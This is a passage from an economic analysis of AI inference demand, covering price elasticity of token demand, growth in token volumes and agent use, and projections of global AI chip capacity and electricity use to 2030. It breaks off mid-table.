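### Why spending totals don't reveal an elasticity

Many commentators infer a high elasticity because AI spending has risen while prices have fallen. Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment company Apollo, wrote in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* that total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. Slok called this the Jevons paradox in action. Rogelberg (2026) repeated the argument in Fortune, in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even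 more on AI*. However, Slok's figures cover different periods, about three years for the fall in price and about half a year for the rise in spending.

A worse problem is that the spending figure comes from an index, by the data company Silicon Data, that measures price rather than total spending. The note under Slok's own chart defines the index as a price per million tokens. Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes it as an average price across more than 400 models, weighted by how much customers spend on each.

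Suppose customers spend $100 on a model that costs $1 per million tokens and $100 on one that costs $10. The index is $5.50. If they then spend the whole $200 on the expensive model, the index nearly doubles to $10, although total spending hasn't changed and the number of tokens has fallen from 110 million to 20 million. The real index probably doubled because buyers moved to more expensive models, which is some evidence of their demand for quality but very little evidence of how they respond to price.

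*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had noticed the index starting to fall in June. By September, Ramp's spending data also showed a 41 percent fall since March in the average price American businesses paid per million tokens, from $1.15 to $0.68. Ramp's economist attributed this both to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. The share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September.

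The index is an average price, so it changes whenever customers switch models. Its movements therefore don't measure the price elasticity of demand, and neither a rise nor the fall is evidence for or against a Jevons effect.

Accurate figures for total spending or total tokens would still not be enough. In the demand model used earlier, with T for tokens, p for their price and A for the overall size of demand, total spending is:

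p × T = A × p^(1−e)

When spending rises as p falls, either e is above 1 or A has grown. The consulting firm Bain, whose figures Rogelberg reports, found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens grew by 450 percent, or 5.5 times. The same two numbers fit very different elasticities:

| Growth in demand from causes other than price | Growth left for price to explain | Implied elasticity |
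|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 times | 2.5 |
| 2 times | 2.75 times | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 1.8 times | 0.9 |
| 5.5 times | None | 0 |

Bain's analysts mention causes other than price. Companies upgraded to better models, and agents that could handle harder jobs used more tokens per request. The price figure is also uncertain, because Demirer and colleagues found that the average price on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025. If the price fell by less than that figure, the elasticity would be higher in every row with growth left to explain.

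More recent totals have the same weakness. At Vercel, which connects software developers to many AI models, customers' cost per token fell to 43 percent of its April 2026 level by October. Total spending rose, according to Woolf, so token use must have grown to more than 2.3 times its April level. That would mean an elasticity above 1 if price were the only cause. But Woolf attributes the rise to models improving faster than they got cheaper, which is growth in A.

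Data from August 2026 seem to point the other way. Ramp's top 1 percent of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent that month. From August 1 to early September, the average price businesses paid fell 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic. If the top spenders' price fell 30 percent, their tokens per employee rose by almost 30 percent, which would give an elasticity of 0.7. But by then companies had begun to set budgets and steer employees toward cheaper models. Uber, for example, capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee after using up its annual budget in four months. Such limits reduce A, so this calculation probably understates the response to price.

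To separate the two effects, researchers need a price change that was unrelated to demand. OpenAI's list-price cuts in July come closer than most, because OpenAI attributes them to more efficient models and software. Woolf gives more weight to competition from Anthropic and from cheap open models, which would mean that rivals were cutting prices at the same time. A large seller could run a better test by offering randomly chosen customers different prices, fixed for a year, and recording what they bought, including from other sellers. No company has published such an experiment.

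### Data centers since 2010

Data centers provide a longer record of efficiency and demand, though their electricity use covers all kinds of computing. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet and colleagues estimated that data centers did about 6.5 times as much computing work in 2018 as in 2010, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 percent, to 205 terawatt-hours a year. Electricity use per unit of work must have fallen to about a sixth of its 2010 level, so efficiency nearly kept pace with demand.

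If the full cost of computing had also fallen to a sixth, and nothing else had increased demand, these figures would imply an elasticity of almost exactly 1. Smartphones, online video and the move to cloud services surely increased demand too, which would make the true elasticity lower. But electricity is only part of the cost of computing, and if the full cost fell by less than a factor of six, the elasticity could have been higher. The record therefore fits a long-run elasticity near 1 but doesn't rule out one well above or below it.

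Data centers' electricity use then began to grow quickly. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that show growth of about 12 percent a year from 2017, reaching about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That growth rate implies about 210 terawatt-hours in 2018, close to Masanet and colleagues' figure. In the agency's main scenario, data centers use around 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, mostly because of AI. That would require growth of nearly 16 percent a year from 2024.

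The faster growth doesn't prove that customers became more responsive to price. Rottenberg and colleagues attribute it to cloud computing, online media, social networks and AI. New services like these can raise demand even when prices don't change. Efficiency gains may also have slowed.

The history of data centers shows that a cap's effect depends heavily on what it limits. A cap on their electricity use set slightly above the 2010 level would hardly have restricted anyone for most of the decade, but by 2024 it would have held use to roughly half of what people wanted. A cap on the amount of computing would have started to restrict use almost immediately, because computing grew more than sixfold while electricity use stayed nearly flat.

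### A range for the whole market

A market elasticity between 0.2 and 0.8 is defensible for responses within a few months, with 0.5 as a middle value. The estimates for competing sellers and products are mostly around 0.8 to 1.2, but all of them include switching that would disappear if every price fell together. The later cloud studies found 0.5 to 0.9, which probably includes some switching too. The lower end of the range is more of a guess, but an elasticity near zero is hard to believe when so many developers choose every week which jobs are worth giving to AI.

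Over several years, an elasticity of 0.7 to 1.5 seems reasonable, with a middle value of about 1. The range starts near the top of the short-run range because users should respond more when they have time to redesign their products and working methods. The upper end corresponds to the row in Bain's figures where demand doubled for reasons other than price. Demand probably grew at least that much for such reasons, given how much AI agents improved in 2025. An elasticity of 2 is possible if agents become far more useful as tokens get cheaper, but no market data yet support it.

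The table applies these elasticities to one year of progress at the middle rates adopted earlier. FLOP per token falls by a factor of 3 and the price per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.4, so the price per token falls by a factor of 4.2. We assume that nothing else changes demand.

| Elasticity | Tokens people want | Computation people want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 0.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 0.7 times |
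| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 0.9 times |
| 0.8 | 3.2 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 4.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5 | 8.6 times | 2.9 times |

If all this progress came at once and then stopped, the example cap would probably not limit AI use for some months, but it would start to bind as people found more uses for cheaper tokens. In practice, prices fall every year, so users are always adjusting to earlier falls. The long-run elasticity therefore matters more for a cap meant to last until 2030, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether it is above or below 1.

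## What besides price is driving demand, and could it level off?

Price explains very little of the growth in AI use in early 2026. According to YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026), the average price customers paid per token through programming interfaces (APIs) fell by only 6 percent from January to the end of May. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about the same period. If Anthropic's prices also fell by 6 percent, lower prices could explain that growth only if the elasticity of demand were about 28. Some of the added revenue came from rivals' customers, but most of the rest must reflect growth in A, the overall size of demand in the earlier model.

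Besides new users and new uses, A grows when each job takes more tokens, because models reason for longer or work as agents.

### Token volumes

Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month across its products in May 2025 and 980 trillion in July, according to the investor Tunguz. Google (2025) reported over 1.3 quadrillion in October, more than 20 times as many as a year earlier. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited a newer figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month. That figure very likely includes both input and output tokens, and AI summaries in Google Search probably account for much of it.

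Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide. That is about 5 billion a second, four times Google's total. Epoch AI estimates that both totals are growing around tenfold a year.

Some newer figures cover only part of the market. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. According to the investment firm a16z, OpenRouter handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion. *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (东方财富网, 2026) gives OpenRouter's weekly total as 46.7 trillion by mid-June 2026, but presents it as a figure for the whole world.

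China's figures are larger and harder to interpret. CAICT, a state research institute, estimated that the country used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). But TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives 140 trillion for March. If both figures are right, daily use barely grew from December to March and then rose 3.6-fold by June. A change in what the totals include could also explain the jump.

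| Tokens processed by | Earlier, trillion a day | Later, trillion a day | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google products | 16 (May 2025) | 104 (May 2026) | 6.6 times in a year |
| Google's API | 10 (October 2025) | 46 (October 2026) | About 4.5 times in a year |
| OpenRouter | Just over 1 (late 2025) | 6.7 (June 2026) | 6 to 7 times in about half a year |
| China | About 130 (December 2025) | 500 (June 2026) | Nearly 4 times in half a year |

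China's June total is higher than Exponential View's estimate for the whole world from a few months earlier, which works out to 440 trillion tokens a day. The June total also conflicts with a forecast that China would use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, reported in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026). China would pass that number even if daily use stayed at its June level until December. The sources probably count different things, so growth within one series is better evidence than a comparison between two.

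Tenfold growth now looks too high for Google. Its total grew 6.6-fold in the year to May 2026, and from October 2025 to May 2026 it grew at about 4.5-fold a year, the same rate as its API.

### More users and longer jobs

Token use is growing faster than the number of people using AI. Rijo reports that Google's Gemini app had just over a billion monthly users in October 2026, about 1.5 times as many as a year earlier. If the number of API users also grew 1.5-fold, the number of tokens per API user about tripled.

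The number of people using agents is growing much faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Fewer than 1 percent of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but Codex produced 16.5 percent of the output tokens that personal accounts received from Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore got about 20 times as many tokens from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT.

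If everyone with a personal account used Codex that heavily, those accounts would receive about 17 times as many tokens, even with no new customers. This multiple is too high to use as a forecast because early adopters tend to be the heaviest users.

Better models also lead people to hand over longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Among the personal users they sampled, the share who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026.

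A new model can raise use suddenly. The median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use, valued at API prices, rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to values that Willison (2026), a software developer, read off a chart. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

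### Tokens per task

A short question and answer may take 750 tokens. Models that reason before answering have lengthened answers from hundreds of tokens to sometimes tens of thousands, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. Gartner expects token use to grow faster than token costs fall, so total spending on inference would rise.

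Difficult jobs can far exceed Gartner's range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, which is 40,000 times as many as in the short question and answer.

AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, based on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks.

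| Task | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 750 |
| Answer after long reasoning | Up to tens of thousands |
| Agent doing one minute of human work | Thousands |
| Agent doing one hour of human work | Millions |
| AISI's 20-hour cyberattack | At least 30 million |
| Agent rebuilding a program, weeks of human work | Up to 1 billion |

The figures for agents are only orders of magnitude. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a roughly thousandfold rise, from thousands of tokens to millions, is steeper than the proportional relationship AISI found.

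Demand could rise a lot as agents become able to do longer tasks, if the tokens a task uses grow in proportion to the time it would take a person. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, tokens per task would rise about 5.9-fold a year if people always gave agents the longest tasks they could handle. Actual growth is probably slower, because people also have many short tasks and newer models can do some tasks with fewer tokens.

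Newer models also get more out of extra tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models go from cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours to ones that take 14. Older models gained less. Users therefore have a reason to run better models for longer, even if the price per token stays the same.

### Why agents depend less on human attention

Chatbot users read most of the answers themselves, which limits how much output they can use. At 250 words a minute, a person would read about 160,000 tokens in eight hours. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, and the user may look only at the final result. One person can also run several agents at once, and those agents can start others.

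Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumes users would accept, that is about 9 million output tokens a day, more than 50 times what a person could read. The actual number would be lower if agents spent much of that time waiting for programs to run.

Few people outside OpenAI work this way. In one week in June 2026, about two thirds of Codex users with personal or company accounts never ran two tasks at the same time. Among OpenAI employees, 11 percent never did, and 29 percent ran five or more at once.

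OpenAI's researchers are probably the clearest example of demand with few limits. By mid-August 2026, the research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than 1 before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

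Edelman and Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. They fitted a trend whose growth rate could change partway through, so the monthly doubling applies only to the latest part of the trend. Output tokens grew at a similar rate over a longer period. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks.

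Doubling every month can't last long. At that rate, $600 a day per researcher would become about $2.5 million a day after one year. OpenAI is an unusual employer because it sets no limit on its staff's use and doesn't pay API prices for its own models. The dollar values may also overstate growth in computation, since they rise whenever researchers switch to a more expensive model.

Customers can face very large bills for agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that 100 agents run by Steinberger, a developer, cost $13,000 each per month. Even with optimization, each agent would cost about $3,000 a month.

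### Why tokens are a poor measure of FLOP

Agents raise token counts much more than they raise computation, because most of the text they send comes from the cache. Suppose a chat takes 1,000 tokens, all new, and an agent's task takes 30,000, of which 27,000 come from the cache. The agent's task has 30 times as many tokens, but only three times as many new ones. The model still has to attend to the cached text, so computation rises more than threefold, but probably much less than thirtyfold.

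Model size makes an even larger difference. Epoch AI could not determine the average size of the models behind the world's tokens. Exponential View estimates that the world uses 5 billion tokens a second. If each took as much computation as a token from Kimi K2.6, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It would be 3.2 × 10^19 with models a tenth of Kimi's size and 3.2 × 10^21 with models ten times its size.

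Smaller models serve a lot of people. Google's head, Pichai (2026), described strong demand for the company's inexpensive Flash models in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. He also said that the cost of an answer in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, was at its lowest since launch. In October, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite. Those accounts had previously also included Flash and Pro.

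YipitData found that large companies buying AI through cloud services shifted more of their tokens to the most capable models in the first five months of 2026. But customers on OpenRouter, who pay more attention to price, moved to cheaper models, and the average price per token there fell by about 15 percent from the start of the year to the end of March as a result.

Chip supply provides a rough check. Computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, so if tokens grew tenfold, the average FLOP per counted token probably fell to about a quarter. The fall could have been smaller if chips were busier or if companies moved many of them from training to inference.

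### What could make demand level off

The time people need to check AI's work could limit demand. Suppose a lawyer can check ten contracts a day. Once AI drafts ten, the lawyer has no use for an eleventh, however cheap tokens become, so demand is almost completely inelastic. If each contract took the same number of tokens, a threefold fall in FLOP per token over a year would cut the lawyer's demand for computation by two thirds.

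OpenAI's data offer some support for this limit. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. But agents' success rates rose between January and July 2026. If AI can do more of the checking, the lawyer can get through more contracts, and the checking itself uses tokens.

AISI found that extra computation helped most where an agent could test its own work, for example by running code. But on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score stopped rising within its usual token budget. Demand for reasoning therefore seems to have a saturation point for at least some tasks, although Wiesner and colleagues think it has none.

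Company budgets can stop spending from growing without stopping growth in computation. A company with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of 1, so only cheaper hardware raises its demand for computation. If hardware costs fall at the rates adopted earlier, a budget frozen at its 2026 level would buy three to five times as much computation after four years.

Budgets could still slow the growth of the heaviest use. At $600 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's token use would cost about $150,000 a year at API prices, and few employers would pay that unless agents replaced or greatly increased the work of a well-paid employee. SemiAnalysis interviewed large companies about reports that they were setting token budgets after "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. It estimates that customers at or above the 90th percentile provide most API revenue and were unlikely to cut back in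 2026.

Moving to smaller models can reduce demand for computation even while token use grows. If a company sends half its tokens to a model a tenth as large, its computation falls by 45 percent. This saving happens only once, so growth in tokens would eventually outweigh it unless the company kept moving to smaller models. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models if computation becomes scarce, leaving the largest ones for work such as coding, where customers will pay more.

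Software engineers alone could still add much more demand. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees average about 1 million output tokens a day, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers are allowed to spend would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used as many tokens as Meta's employees, they would generate about 14 trillion output tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's rough estimate for all of Google's products. If they used 25 million each, they would generate about 350 trillion a day.

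### Evidence from late 2026

One earlier slowdown was temporary. In October 2025, Tunguz noted that Google's monthly token total had grown by about 250 trillion a month between May and July, but by only 107 trillion a month after that. From October 2025 to May 2026, growth averaged about 260 trillion a month. Percentage growth was still much slower than in the year to October 2025, when the total rose twentyfold.

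Traffic on Google's API shows no sign of levelling off. It grew by 40 percent in the three months to October 2026, about as fast as in the previous quarter. Limited computing capacity may have slowed that growth, since Pichai said in July that Google was still short of it. A slowdown in traffic growth could therefore reflect a shortage of chips rather than weaker demand.

In China, use grew while prices rose. CAICT found that the average price of Chinese model services almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. If users paid the higher price and the elasticity was 0.5, a fourfold rise in tokens over half a year implies that demand would have grown about 5.6-fold at a constant price. Some of the price increase probably reflects better models, and people using free apps did not pay it, but cheaper tokens can hardly explain the growth. People in the industry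 point to agents, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

The best evidence of levelling off comes from American businesses. In the Ramp data described earlier, the heaviest spenders cut back in August 2026, although SemiAnalysis had expected otherwise, and businesses shifted some use away from the most advanced models. Both changes restrain demand for FLOP more than demand for tokens, because prices were falling and the cheaper models are probably smaller. Growth in Gemini users has also slowed, to about 5 percent in the three months to October. But Google's API traffic grew eight times as fast as the number of users in those months, so slower user growth might not slow token growth much while agents are still spreading.

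## How much inference might the world run in 2030 without a cap?

Without a cap, the amount of inference in 2030 will be either what the world's chips can perform or what people want to buy at a price that covers its cost, whichever is smaller. Forecasters know more about the chips, because companies order them and arrange power for them years ahead, so most projections to 2030 are of supply.

### Installed capacity

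In January 2026, Epoch AI released a database of chip sales that put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The database counts chips on delivery and does not subtract retired ones, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

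As of May, Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes a quarter or two, so probably only 12 to 16 million of them were running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 12.6 million by mid-2025, and Li found that total 8-bit capacity then grew 2.6 times in a year, which gives a newer total of about 33 million by mid-2026. At that rate, the total will reach about 52 million at the end of 2026, with about 41 million running if installation takes one quarter.

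*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher world total of 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. It reports that more than 60 large sites have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. However, the 12 million appears to include sites still under construction, so 44 million may be too high.

One H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The 52 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 could therefore reach about 10^23 FLOP/s at 8 bits, or roughly half that at 16 bits.

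### The share used for inference

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 computation about evenly between inference and research, which includes training, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. The paper also estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably less than half of what was running worldwide.

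Much less is known about the rest. Some of it runs open models or generates images and video, and a lot of it runs recommender systems, which select the posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts estimated that these systems used about half of Meta's AI capacity in mid-2025. Running them is inference too, so it counts toward the example cap even though it produces no tokens.

If the five developers used half their capacity for inference and everyone else used between 30 and 70 percent, inference took up roughly 40 to 60 percent of the world's capacity. The calculations below use half. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) assumes that only 20 percent of computation goes to inference that earns money, but it describes this as conservative, and the figure leaves out free users and developers' own use.

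The example cap applies to operations performed, and chips rarely run at full speed. If the 41 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026 spend half their time on inference and average 30 percent of their peak speed, the world performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s of inference, about 120 times Aguirre's proposed limit for a single system.

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of several. The same method gives about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2025, but multiplying the estimate of 5 billion tokens a second worldwide by Kimi K2.6's computation per token gives only a fifteenth of that. Larger models, long contexts, recommenders and developers' uncounted internal use could explain much of the gap. Chips may also be idle more than 70 percent of the time. A government would have to measure the world's current inference before it could write that amount into law as a number of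 FLOP.

The projections below are multiples of the 2026 level, so they don't depend on this starting figure. They do depend on changes in the share used for inference, but growth from 50 percent to 80 percent would multiply inference by only 1.6, which is small next to the possible growth in chips. Agents may well raise the share, while developers could lower it by using more of their chips to train and test new models. The legal treatment of trial answers in reinforcement learning could also change the share substantially in either direction.

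### Growth rates and what they measure

Small differences in yearly growth become large over four years.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 39 times |
| Capacity of all chips sold to date | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 46 times |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 119 times |
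| Capacity assumed in Epoch AI's May 2026 projection | Future years | 3.4 times | 134 times |

The first figure, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measures sales, while the second measures the total stock. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that rate, because recent sales come to make up most of the stock. The stock tripled in 2025, when sales from the 2023 boom were still fairly recent, and then grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 a year.

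Epoch AI estimated the growth rate of 3.3 from quarterly sales, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, which raises the average. The rate of 3.4 in the May projection is probably too high for the same reason. On the latest evidence, 2.5 is a better guide, though it may also be slightly high. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

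Li's figure of 4.6 times a year for agentic inference capacity would be the wrong rate for projecting operations.

### Projections based on electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers' electricity use to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The forecast covers all data centers, including those that do no AI work. The IEA expects use by AI alone to triple, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

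In its newest outlook, from November 2026, the IEA forecasts that data centres will use approximately 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Its 2025 forecast was only slightly lower, at 945 terawatt-hours. AI use and investment have grown enormously since then, but the agency thinks equipment shortages will limit construction. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* also describes three other cases, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, that differ in how fast AI spreads, how efficient it becomes and how much the energy sector limits its growth.

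Suppose that operations per unit of electricity grow by 40 percent a year, Rahman's rate for leading chips. They would increase by a factor of 5.4 over five years, so tripling AI's electricity would allow about 16 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025. Capacity would rise from 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to about 270 million by the end of 2030, five times the level at the end of 2026.

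The IEA's projection for 2030 is probably too low. If chip capacity grows 2.6 times a year and efficiency grows 1.4 times, AI's power use grows almost 1.9 times a year and triples in less than two years. It would reach the IEA's 2030 level in early 2027, and for the projection to hold, nearly all later growth would have to come from more efficient chips. The IEA could still be right if many of the chips companies have bought don't have power yet or are running well below their rated speed.

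### Projections based on investment

The IEA also expects $4 trillion of spending on AI data centers by 2030, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). If companies spend it evenly from 2027 to 2030, that is $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach that rate during 2026, so the IEA's figure implies roughly flat spending.

Capacity would still grow quickly if spending stayed flat. Sales in 2026 should add about 32 million H100-equivalents. If the same money buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, as assumed earlier for hardware cost, companies would add roughly 260 to 390 million more by the end of 2030. Total capacity would then be six to nine times its 2026 level.

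Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise another 75 percent in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Epoch AI calculates that when spending grows about 70 percent a year, computing capacity grows two- to threefold annually. If spending kept growing at 70 percent, AI investment would reach about $8 trillion a year by 2030, and capacity would reach 27 to 43 times its 2026 level.

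### How an earlier forecast has done

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25 times a year. The forecast excluded chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100, but this makes little difference to the total because most capacity is in newer chips.

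That path would reach about 28 million in mid-2026, compared with the 33 million implied by Epoch AI's data. The forecast has been a bit low so far, though it may have counted chips at a different stage of delivery. The forecast ended in 2027, but if growth continued at the same rate for four years from the end of 2026, capacity would multiply by 26.

### The projections compared

The table puts these forecasts on one scale. The first row starts from mid-2025, and the others start from 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. None of the forecasters published their figures in this form.

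| Basis of the projection | H100-equivalents at end of 2030 | 8-bit FLOP/s | Multiple of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA: AI electricity triples from 2025 to 2030 | 270 million | 5 × 10^23 | 5 |
| IEA: $4 trillion spent over four years | 310 to 440 million | 6 to 9 × 10^23 | 6 to 9 |
| AI 2027's growth rate continues | 1.3 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 26 |
| Spending grows 70 percent a year | 1.4 to 2.2 billion | 3 to 4 × 10^24 | 27 to 43 |
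| Growth since 2024 continues | 2.0 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 39 |
| Epoch AI's May 2026 projection | 7 billion | 1.4 × 10^25 | 134 |

The two lowest rows come from an institution that starts from power plants and budgets, while the others extend a trend in chips or spending. Continuing those trends would be very expensive. If hardware costs keep falling by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, growth of 2.5 times a year would require $8 to $14 trillion of spending in 2030 alone. Growth of 3.4 times a year would require $26 to $47 trillion, which is at least a fifth of the world's current annual output.

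Epoch AI makes a similar point about the leading developers, which have been expanding faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, partly because the company took a larger share of the world's chips. That share cannot exceed 100 percent. In one illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, continuing to grow fourfold a year would require the world's spending on AI to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

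Money may already be getting tighter. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to keep spending, but lenders will want to see revenue.

### Power, memory and packaging

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center power for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 41 million running worldwide at the end of 2026 would need about 45 gigawatts.

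If capacity then grew 39-fold while chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, AI would need about ten times as much power, or 460 gigawatts. Used constantly, that is around 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, an eighth of the world electricity demand implied by the IEA's figures for 2030. Growth on that scale is very hard to imagine by 2030. Growth of 134 times would require over 40 percent of world electricity demand, which is close to impossible by then.

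Companies can build a data center in two to three years, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks to data centers. A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own gas power station, but it then has to wait for a turbine. Governments could shorten some of these delays by approving projects faster, but this would not increase the supply of turbines.

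The IEA's list also includes memory and advanced packaging. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the stacks and the processor into one unit. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can hold up finished chips even when there are plenty of processors.

Li and Bye treat memory as the main bottleneck on AI hardware through 2027 and base their estimate of future supply on planned memory shipments. Newer designs also need more memory for the same amount of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory and a GB200 rack has 13.4, but their 8-bit speeds are about the same, so the newer rack uses roughly 50% more memory per H100-equivalent. If memory stays scarce, total FLOP/s will grow more slowly than memory shipments, though each FLOP/s will be more useful for agents.

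Supply can still rise abruptly when manufacturers switch to a new design. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent to 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total sales that quarter were 2.5 times those of a year earlier, these chips made up about a fifth of the total.

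Memory and packaging will probably limit inference most over the next two years. Manufacturers can build more factories by 2030 if they expect demand to last, so electricity and money seem more likely to set the limit by then.

### Is demand growing faster than capacity?

The projections so far are of how much computation the world could supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* offers only rough evidence about demand. It estimates how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's FLOP/s, which is close to the share probably used for inference.

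| Prompt length | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
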